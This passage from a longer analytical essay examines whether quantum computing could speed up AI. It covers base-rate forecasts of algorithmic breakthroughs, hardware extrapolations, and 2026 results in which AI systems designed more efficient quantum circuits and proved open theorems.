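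Estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic-curve keys, which protect Bitcoin and much of the internet, have also fallen. In March 2026 a Google group estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key within minutes. That is about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Most of the computation consists of repeatedly adding points on a curve. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, have since reduced the resources needed for each addition with the help of AI agents. They warn that the published designs are hard to rank because researchers count resources differently and use different standards of evidence.

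Google supported its claim with a cryptographic proof that its circuits exist, without publishing them. Withholding the circuits is a sensible precaution, but it may make forecasting harder. If researchers keep their best attacks secret, the public record will lag behind what is possible.

These estimates will probably keep falling. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) says experts take it for granted that current quantum algorithms are far from optimal. But the best end-to-end estimate for training a trillion-parameter model on a quantum computer is about 4 trillion years for 100 steps. If that time halved about every 1.3 years, as the RSA estimates did between 2012 and 2025, it would still take more than half a century to fall to one year. A quantum speedup for AI training in the next few decades therefore probably requires a breakthrough.

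### What a base rate can tell us

Irregular events can still be predictable on average. Insurers don't know which houses will burn down next year, but they can estimate how many will. A forecaster could similarly estimate the rate of breakthroughs from how often they have happened so far.

Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The forecaster starts with a prior, which says how plausible each rate was before looking at the record, and multiplies it by this chance. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After $T$ years without a breakthrough, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is then

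$$1-\frac{T}{T+t}$$

In the 32 years since 1994, nobody has found an end-to-end quantum speedup for mainstream AI training. With $T=32$ and $t=10$, the formula gives a 24 percent chance of one in the next ten years. A Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to low rates, replaces the fraction with its square root, which lowers the estimate to 13 percent on the same evidence.

If the record contains $k$ breakthroughs, the fraction is raised to the power $k+1$ with the uniform prior and $k+\tfrac12$ with the Jeffreys prior. The next table applies this to several ways of counting:

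| What counts as a breakthrough | Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup for mainstream AI training, since 1994 | 0 in 32 years | 24% | 13% |
| The same, since the algorithm for linear equations in 2008 | 0 in 18 years | 36% | 20% |
| The same, since the transformer, the basis of current language models, in 2017 | 0 in 9 years | 53% | 31% |
| Algorithm as important as Shor's or Grover's, since 1996 | 0 in 30 years | 25% | 13% |
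| The same, since Deutsch's work in 1985 | 2 in 41 years | 48% | 42% |
| Any problem on Babbush and colleagues' list, since 1994 | 15 in 32 years | 99% | 99% |

The first three rows describe the same failure to find a speedup and differ only in the starting date. A later start gives a higher probability because the record is shorter and the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The next two rows differ mainly in whether they include the breakthroughs of 1994 and 1996. The last row is the only one that barely depends on the prior. It suggests that another strong quantum speedup is almost certain within ten years, but that speedup may have nothing to do with AI.

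Both priors also leave out the possibility that there is nothing to find, which is the most extreme form of Shor's second explanation. Suppose a forecaster in 1994 gave this a 50 percent chance, and otherwise put an exponential prior on the rate of breakthroughs, with a mean of one every 20 years. After 32 years without a breakthrough, the forecaster would put the chance that there is nothing to find at 72 percent, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years at about 4.5 percent.

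The rate of breakthroughs may also change over time. If the next decade brings as much research effort as the last 32 years combined, perhaps because AI systems do much of the work, the uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough in that decade and the Jeffreys prior gives 29 percent. Large quantum computers could also raise the rate by letting researchers test heuristics. On the other hand, Babbush and colleagues observe that a smaller share of researchers now works on foundational topics in algorithms, which they attribute partly to incentives that favour safe projects.

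The estimated chance of a relevant discovery within ten years ranges from under 5 percent to over 50 percent, depending on these choices. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, because the high figures mostly come from ignoring the years before 2017 or counting breakthroughs unrelated to AI. Base rates can show little more than that a discovery is unlikely but has a non-negligible chance of happening.

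A newly discovered algorithm may also have no practical use. The paper on linear equations has over 4,000 citations, yet Babbush and colleagues know of no promising real-world application of its algorithm with a better than quadratic speedup. A training algorithm discovered in 2030 would still need a machine that can run it, and would have to cost less than the classical methods available at the time. The chance that quantum computing materially speeds up AI within ten years is therefore well below the chance that such an algorithm is discovered.

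### Two attempts at systematic forecasting

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extrapolated hardware trends. They collected data on 52 quantum computers from 2003 to 2020, then extended the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines into the future. To combine the two, they calculated how many physical qubits one good logical qubit would need in a surface code:

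$$\left[\frac{4\log(\sqrt{10}\,p/p_L)}{\log(p_{th}/p)}+1\right]^2$$

Here $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{th}$ is the threshold of about 1 percent, and $p_L$ is the acceptable logical error rate, set at one in $10^{18}$. With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, the formula gives $63^2$, or 3,969, physical qubits.

"Forecasting timelines of quantum computing" gave a less than 5 percent chance that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 before 2039, with a median estimate of 2050. But in a survey it cites, half of the experts thought this likely or highly likely by 2035. In tests on past data, one value in ten fell outside the model's 90 percent intervals, as expected. But the forecast changed a lot with the choice of data, and using only machines from 2014 onwards made the early end of the range much earlier.

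Sevilla and Riedel also gave less than a 5 percent chance of proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026. They defined this milestone as having enough good physical qubits for one logical qubit with an error rate of one in $10^{18}$, and no machine is close to that. If the milestone only required a logical qubit more reliable than the physical qubits it is made from, the forecast would seem to have failed, because Google's Willow chip demonstrated one in 2024.

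The larger weakness is that they assumed breaking RSA-2048 would always take about 4,100 logical qubits, or roughly 16 million physical ones at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Five years later, Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million physical qubits at the same error rate, about a sixteenth as many. If the number of qubits in the largest machines doubled every 1.6 years, this reduction alone would bring the date forward by more than six years. A forecast that leaves out better algorithms can therefore be years off even if it gets the hardware trend right.

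Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, take algorithms into account, including ones that nobody has discovered. The classical computer is the hare, because it runs faster, and the quantum computer is the tortoise, which can sometimes take a shortcut. Suppose the classical algorithm takes $f(n)$ steps on a problem of size $n$, the quantum one takes $g(n)$, and a classical computer of the same price does $C$ operations in the time of one quantum operation. The quantum computer wins above the size $n^*$ at which

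$$f(n^*)=C\,g(n^*)$$

With $C$ set at a million, a new algorithm that reduces $n^3$ steps to $n$ has its crossover at a problem size of 1,000. The crossover is at a million for a reduction from $n^2$ to $n$, and at a trillion for a reduction from $n$ to $\sqrt n$, as in Grover's search. Forecasters can therefore say which discoveries would matter before anyone makes them.

A training step takes time roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a quadratic speedup breaks even at about $C^2$ parameters. If $C$ were a million, a trillion-parameter model would already be large enough, but a million is probably too low. In the most favourable case from the Google group's 2020 estimates, a quantum step takes about 500,000 times as long as a step on one classical processor. If the quantum computer costs as much as 1,000 such processors, $C$ is about 500 million and the crossover moves to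 roughly $3\times10^{17}$ parameters. The framework is still useful because it replaces a vague question about future insights with a question about hardware prices.

The framework is less reliable for predicting dates. Choi and colleagues extrapolated IBM's roadmap and suggested its systems might have 40,000 physical qubits in 2026 or 2027, but IBM's machines were still far smaller in late 2026. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) turns the framework into a tool and tests how the predicted years change under different companies' roadmaps. This shows the uncertainty, but the predictions still depend on the accuracy of the roadmaps.

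### Do lower bounds make the future predictable?

Some of the future is predictable because mathematical limits hold however creative researchers are. Bennett and his three colleagues proved their limit on how much quantum computers can speed up unordered search before Grover found an algorithm that reaches it. In 2002 Aaronson proved a similar limit for telling whether a function gives every output once or every output twice. If the function has no further structure, no quantum algorithm can do this efficiently, even if we count only its queries to the function.

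However, each of these proofs settles one precisely stated question, and researchers often make progress by asking a different one. Aaronson and Ambainis had considered problems with yes-or-no answers, but Yamakawa and Zhandry got their exponential speedup by choosing a problem with a longer answer. Aaronson said on the panel that they had "changed the question". The speedup for linear equations also came from changing the task. A forecaster who relies on lower bounds has to consider whether AI developers would accept a changed task.

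Reading the data and writing out the parameters are hard to avoid in ordinary training, but these two requirements leave room for an enormous speedup. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training took about six operations per parameter for each token, or around $4\times10^{25}$ operations in total. An ideal algorithm that read each token once and wrote each parameter once would need only about 15 trillion operations, over two trillion times fewer.

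They are more informative when combined with the speed of the hardware. If an error-corrected quantum computer performs those 15 trillion operations one after another, at 10 microseconds each, the ideal algorithm takes about five years. Meta trained the model in a few months. No mathematical insight can shorten that time as long as the quantum computer has to read all the data itself, one token at a time. To go faster, developers would need much faster gates, many quantum computers reading in parallel, or a method that learns as much from far less data.

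## What changes when AI systems do the quantum research?

In 2026, AI systems began to produce the kind of insight that Muehlhauser and Salamon considered unpredictable. They designed much more efficient versions of known quantum circuits and proved theorems that specialists had been stuck on for years. None of these results is clearly a new quantum speedup for a useful problem. One reason is that a computer can check a circuit or a proof automatically, but usually can't check that no classical algorithm is as fast. Past rates of discovery are now a poor guide to the next decade, because AI systems search faster than people did. If little is left to find, though, faster search should also make that clear sooner.

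### Eight circuits from one model

The AI company Anthropic and physicists at Harvard published a well-documented example in October 2026, in the preprint *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes how Andi Gu and colleagues gave the model Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight routines used in chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation and number theory. Claude wrote each circuit as a Python program. A separate program checked the circuit and scored it by multiplying its qubit count by its Toffoli gate count. Claude then used the score to revise the circuit, with no human input between rounds.

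People still shaped the search. According to Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026), the researchers chose the tasks and set the conditions. In early experiments, Claude tended to doubt its improvements and return to well-known methods, so they made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally told it to think more broadly.

Claude reduced the number of both qubits and gates in seven of the eight tasks. The eighth, modular inversion, best illustrates what Claude contributed. The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Breaking elliptic-curve encryption requires this operation on 256-bit numbers, and it accounts for most of the computation in adding two points on the curve.

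Fast classical methods for inversion choose between branches at every step. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it can't erase the information about which branch it took. Suppose one step adds 1 to a number if it is odd, then halves it either way. Both 3 and 4 become 2, so a circuit that keeps only the 2 can't run backwards. Earlier approaches stored a record of the branches in extra qubits. Claude looked for a way to work out each branch later from the remaining numbers. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* reports that Claude's first rules worked for small numbers but failed at 256 bits. Claude then analysed the algebra and derived a rule that works at full size. The search took 53 hours.

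### What the circuits are compared with

Several other groups ran similar searches in 2026. The next table shows the main results next to their baselines:

| Task | AI used | Earlier design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding points on an elliptic curve | Claude Mythos 5 | 838 qubits, 69.5 million Toffoli gates | 935 qubits, 4.0 million |
| The same, in an open contest | Various coding agents | Google's circuit, with a product of qubits and gates of 3.0 billion | 1,151 qubits, 1.3 million, a product of 1.5 billion |
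| Breaking RSA-2048 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 1,435 qubits, 6.4 billion | 2,433 qubits, 0.98 billion |
| Simulating laser fusion | Google's Gemini 4 | 5,650 qubits | 4,338 qubits, at 11.8 times lower cost |

The headline that Claude cut gates 17-fold comes from the first row, where the earlier design, by Luo and colleagues, uses very few qubits but a huge number of gates. Another earlier design, by Schrottenloher, uses 1,446 qubits but only 1.9 million gates. Its product of qubits and gates is 2.7 billion, compared with 3.7 billion for Claude's circuit. Claude's circuit is therefore worse than Schrottenloher's by the measure used to guide the search, but it is still useful as a new compromise for machines with few qubits.

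Anthropic's largest reduction, more than 9,100-fold in the product of qubits and gates, is for a decoder used in DQI, Google's optimisation algorithm. The number of qubits fell 79-fold, from about 190,000 to 2,395. Anthropic also reports a 12-fold cut in gates compared with Google's earlier decoder. The 9,100-fold and 12-fold figures probably use different baselines, since a 79-fold cut in qubits and a 12-fold cut in gates multiply to only about 950.

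Part of the saving comes from accepting rare failures. *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026) explains that the new decoder reserves 19 qubits for certain intermediate results, instead of the 665 needed in the worst case. In 403 million simulations, about one run in 10,000 needed more than 19. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* warns that this does not mean the whole computer shrinks from 665 qubits to 19.

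The contest in the second row began after Google withheld its circuits for breaking elliptic-curve keys but released the program that tests them. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people and their AI agents used this program to compete on a public leaderboard. By 26 July they had cut the product of qubits and gates by 86 percent, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion. But the starting circuit was far from the best known, so the halving of Google's figure is more informative. The contest also made the task slightly easier by supplying one of the two curve points as an ordinary number, when the full attack needs it in superposition. A version without this shortcut scores about 2.0 billion and gave correct answers on 99.8 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

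For RSA-2048, Li and colleagues let up to 24 primes share each table look-up, whereas Gidney's 2025 design handled the primes one at a time. Their circuit needs 6.5 times fewer Toffoli gates than his but 70 percent more logical qubits. A version with slightly fewer qubits than Gidney's saves only 28 percent of the Toffoli gates. Li and colleagues haven't estimated the number of physical qubits. Their designs with the most sharing use nearly 90 simpler two-qubit gates per Toffoli gate, compared with about 13 in their smallest design, and it isn't yet clear how much this reduces the saving.

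The fusion result comes from Google DeepMind, which announced it in November 2026. CIOL reports that DeepMind's agents also cut the resources needed to simulate a light-sensitive molecule by a factor of eight, sped up a common routine for calculating arcsines 290-fold, and improved one implementation of Grover's search by a factor of 2.57. The first error-corrected quantum computers will probably still be too small to run the improved algorithms. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) takes a similar approach to a problem in finance.

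Nobody has run any of these circuits on a quantum computer. The savings are in the number of qubits and gates, but a real machine's running time also depends on its layout, its error correction and how many operations it can do at once.

### Checking a circuit that nobody can run

These searches work because a program can test each design within minutes or even seconds, although classical computers can't simulate large quantum computers. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*. Checking an arbitrary quantum circuit becomes intractable above roughly 40 qubits, but the most resource-intensive parts of many quantum algorithms are ordinary arithmetic, such as adding, multiplying and looking up numbers in tables. If such a circuit receives an ordinary number instead of a superposition, it never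 creates a superposition itself, so a simulator has to track only one bit per qubit and an overall phase.

The tester runs the circuit on 10,240 random inputs. A circuit that fails on more than 1 percent of inputs has less than a one in $10^{38}$ chance of passing every test. To stop anyone from tailoring a circuit to the tests, the tester generates the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so changing the circuit also changes the tests.

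These tests also say something about superpositions, which are what the circuit will process in practice. If it fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability of any later measurement result changes by at most

$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

For the decoder that fails once in 10,000 runs, this is 2 percent. The bound holds only if each input is as likely to come up in the tests as in the real computation.

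Random tests miss very rare failures. In Li and colleagues' circuits, some numbers overflow their registers with a probability of about one in ten billion. The team therefore calculated an upper limit on how often this happens. It also used two separate programs to check six complete circuits on every prime those circuits use.

Google DeepMind's agents prove their circuits correct instead of testing them. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, which appears to describe the same project, explains how. Researchers use the proof-checking program Lean to specify what a quantum program must do and what resources it may use. A team of AI agents then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Lean checks every step and returns error messages until the proof is complete. The agents post solutions, partial results and dead ends to a shared wiki, and criticise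 each other's ideas in scheduled conferences. This method can handle circuits that no classical computer could simulate.

By contrast, the Lean proofs for Anthropic's circuits cover only some key mathematical statements, so confidence in the rest depends on tests. AI agents are also helping to build the tools for such proofs. In *QEDIA* (2026), a project for verifying quantum programs, agents wrote the Lean proofs under human supervision.

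Even a complete Lean proof can mislead if people specified the wrong thing to prove. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a framework for AI-written quantum algorithms, cites a warning by Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues that when an AI system translates an argument into Lean, the ordinary-language version may still be wrong even if Lean accepts the translation.

Error correction suits automatic checking as well. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) had a language model design circuits that prepare logical qubits, operate on them and move them between codes. These circuits use only gates that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. For a code of distance 5, which can correct two errors, the checker tests every possible fault, alone and in pairs. This work could help quantum computers arrive earlier, whereas the circuits in the table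 reduce what a quantum computer has to do once it exists.

### How an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Many copies of an unreleased Anthropic AI model worked together to produce the proof that exponential savings in queries need structured inputs. They searched the literature, proposed, combined and tested ideas, and supervised each other's work. Turturean chose the problem and built the research system at his company, Physical Superintelligence. 72news.ru's *Глава Минторга США согласился дать показания из-за скандала с Nvidia* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, calls the model Fable 5.2, but Turturean's paper doesn't name it.

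The system started from known results about how sets of bits can overlap and set itself the goal of extending them to fractional certificates. It proposed the central inequality early but proved it only after finding and proving two others. On the third day it had a complete proof, which Lean then checked. This version guaranteed an influence of only $(v/d)^{22}$, where $v$ is the variance and $d$ the degree. When asked to keep working on open problems, the system reduced the exponent to 11 and then to 7. For a quantum algorithm with 10 queries and tolerances of 10 percent, this lowered the limit on classical queries from about $7\times10^{103}$ to $7\times10^{34}$.

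The paper also shows that a related inequality, conjectured by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, is false as they stated it.

People did much of the work of making the result understandable. A model drafted the paper, and Turturean reviewed and edited it. Guy Blanc and three colleagues at Stanford then wrote a shorter explanation for experts. According to 72news.ru, they consider the proof a large advance on all earlier work and say it combines known ideas in a new and more complex way.

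The Lean check makes this proof more trustworthy than the failed one from 2019. Ambainis told New Scientist he had already accepted that he wouldn't solve the problem himself. Lovett thinks that mathematicians can adopt the proof's techniques but that its practical effect on quantum computers is unclear.

### A correct proof that its best reader didn't understand

Earlier, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about games played with entangled qubits. In such a game, a referee asks two players one question each. The players can't communicate, and they win if their answers together satisfy the game's rule. Suppose their best strategy wins 85 percent of the time. If they play 100 copies at once and use that strategy on each copy independently, they win every copy with probability $0.85^{100}$, or about one in ten million. They may be able to do better, because each player sees all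 their questions before answering any and can coordinate answers across the copies. The problem of how quickly the chance of winning every copy must still fall as copies are added is known as quantum parallel repetition.

Henry Yuen, a theorist who worked on this problem for years as a graduate student, proved in 2016 that entangled players' best chance of winning every copy of the game falls at least as fast as some inverse power of the number of copies. OpenAI's proof shows that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 a month earlier and that the model made little progress.

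Yuen presumed the proof was correct, because OpenAI said it had a Lean version, but he did not yet understand it. The proof starts where his own paper stopped and uses techniques that he thinks specialists in operator theory probably know. The write-up has many pages of routine set-up and introduces the crucial step without explaining where it came from. He could not tell why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it might prove.

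People often find new algorithms by understanding earlier work, as Shor did with Simon's algorithm. If people can't learn from AI-written proofs, finding algorithms this way will depend more on AI systems.

### Has AI found a new quantum speedup?

The results so far are mainly versions of known algorithms that need fewer resources, and theorems about limits. A new speedup would be a quantum advantage on a useful problem where none was known before. As of late 2026 there is no clear example, though some results come close.

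One candidate is the fourth-power gap in linear algebra that Chakrabarti and colleagues published, for which GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. But the quantum algorithms already existed, and the new result is a limit on competing classical algorithms. Another possible candidate is *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*. The paper claims savings in "asymptotic algorithms", which are judged by how their resource use grows with problem size. Slower growth could let a quantum algorithm outperform a classical one that currently beats it. According to CIOL, though, the project aimed to make existing quantum algorithms more efficient.

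AI systems have also improved classical algorithms. The fast method for 3SAT that Aaronson attributes to an OpenAI model would, if correct, beat a simple use of Grover's search on large enough problems. Better AI systems therefore won't necessarily increase the quantum advantage, because they can improve classical algorithms as well as quantum ones.

Automatic checking helps to explain this pattern. An AI system learns from each attempt only if something tells it whether the attempt was better than the last. For a known routine, a program can check that the answer is right and count the gates. For a stated theorem, Lean can check the proof. A new speedup requires three things, and a program can readily check only one of them:

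- Somebody has to choose a problem that is useful and might suit a quantum computer. There is no automatic score for this.
- The quantum algorithm has to solve it quickly. Lean can verify this if there is a proof.
- Every classical algorithm has to be slower. Theorists can sometimes prove this for the number of queries, but for total running time they can't prove it even for factoring.

Researchers can partly get around the last difficulty by aiming only to beat the best known classical algorithm. For example, they could give AI agents a Lean specification for an algorithm that uses fewer computational resources than any known method, and see whether the agents can find one. Somebody would still have to guess which problems and resource limits are worth trying.

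Some of the methods that might matter most for AI also can't be verified by proof. Gradient descent works better on neural networks than anyone can prove, and Lean can't certify the performance of a quantum method like that. Testing such methods may have to wait for large quantum computers.

More efficient circuits alone won't make quantum training practical. A reduction as large as Google DeepMind's for fusion would still leave the estimated time for 100 training steps at more than 300 billion years, down from 4 trillion.

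### Does this make discoveries easier to forecast?

If AI systems do most of the searching, discoveries should depend increasingly on how capable these systems are and how much computing power they get, both of which forecasters can measure. Forecasters could test every new model on the same list of open problems in quantum algorithms and record how many it solves. Yuen's problem suggests why this might work. GPT-5.5 made little progress on it, and OpenAI had a proof about a month later, although Yuen's attempt was presumably far less thorough than OpenAI's.

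Published successes alone are a poor measure, because companies rarely report how many problems their systems failed to solve. The elliptic-curve contest is better evidence in this respect, since its public record includes failed attempts. But secrecy limits what outsiders can track, in code-breaking and elsewhere. Turturean used a model that the public can't access. Khattar and colleagues have published only digital fingerprints of their own best solutions for a new contest with \$150,000 in prizes, and will release the circuits when it ends.

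The gains in existing algorithms look more like a continuation of past progress than the headlines suggest. The Vanguard USA gives Anthropic's figures for simulating FeMoco, which needed an estimated 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 and about 340 million eight years later, an average improvement of about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 2.5-fold to 11.8-fold savings that Google DeepMind reports for simulations would take seven to 20 months. The problems are different, so this is only a rough comparison. The speed of the work stands out more, since Claude's search for an inversion circuit took little more than two days.

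Such gains can't continue forever. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) estimates that circuits for breaking elliptic-curve keys that use modular inversion will always need at least about a third of the resources in its reference estimate. It also finds little room to compress the stored record of branches. Several of these limits apply only to particular designs, so a new idea could get round them. But AI systems may just reach the limits sooner, after which the resources needed to run a known algorithm become easy to predict.

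New speedups are harder, because faster search changes the meaning of the historical record. Take the forecaster from the base-rate calculation who, after 32 years without a useful quantum speedup for AI training, puts the chance that none exists at 72 percent. Now suppose that AI makes the search more productive, so that each calendar year is worth $m$ years at the old pace:

| Years of search per calendar year, $m$ | Chance of discovery within ten years | Chance that none exists, if ten years pass without one |
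|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 76% |
| 3 | 10% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 88% |

A tenfold faster search raises the chance of a discovery about fourfold. No increase in speed can raise that chance above 28 percent, because there is a 72 percent chance that there is nothing to find. If a faster search fails, its failure is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. Faster search therefore makes the next decade harder to predict, but should settle the question sooner.

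These numbers depend on AI systems searching in the right places. If they mostly refine known circuits, because those are easy to score, a tenfold increase in research output might be worth far less than ten years of searching for new speedups. Forecasters most need to know the value of $m$, but none of the 2026 results provides a good estimate of it.

### Which will arrive first?

A quantum computer can help bring about advanced AI only if it becomes useful well before that AI exists. Hardware companies aim for fault-tolerant machines around 2029, though the experts surveyed in 2024 were more cautious. Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, cited by Long and colleagues, estimate that, under stated hardware assumptions, someone will be able to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key between 2027 and 2033.

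Forecasts for AI vary even more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, assuming it arrives this century. The report's demanding definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

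The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a system that can do a day's work would be followed 40 to 45 months (ten doublings) later by one that can do about four years' work. If the trend continued, AI would reach that level around 2030. The two forecasts measure different things, but they give reasonable early and late dates for such AI to arrive.

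If advanced AI and useful quantum computers both arrive around 2030, developers will have built that AI on classical chips. A new chip material or almost any new training algorithm would come too late to help build it. But the AI could start experimenting on quantum computers immediately. This combination is the most likely to produce a burst of new quantum algorithms, which could then speed up later generations of AI.

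If advanced AI arrives around 2030 and quantum computers around 2045, almost all the help will go from AI to quantum computing. AI already does some practical work on quantum computers. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, reports that Claude developed software for the company QuEra that recovers a laser system within seconds of certain failures. OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* reports that it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. Advanced AI would probably bring the hardware before 2045, though people would still have to build and test it.

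Quantum computing has the best chance of speeding up AI development if quantum computers arrive early and AI arrives late. If useful quantum computers arrive around 2030 and AI around 2050, a material discovered by simulation could still matter even if it took ten years to reach mass production. There would also be more time to find a quantum algorithm for training AI. If discoveries continue at the past rate, the chance of finding one is between 2 and 11 percent by 2030 and between 9 and 43 percent by 2050, depending on the forecaster's starting assumptions. The algorithm would have to be found several years before 2050 to make much difference.

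If quantum computers arrive around 2045 and AI around 2050, the five years between them are too short for a new material to help. A training algorithm could still help, but only if researchers had worked it out before they had a large quantum computer to test it on.

The faster AI improves, the sooner it will be best at finding quantum algorithms, but the less it will need them to reach a given level of capability. AI systems can do useful quantum research without matching professionals in every occupation, as the proofs of 2026 show. So even if general AI takes until 2050, the search for quantum algorithms will probably go much faster over the next 24 years than it did over the last 32.
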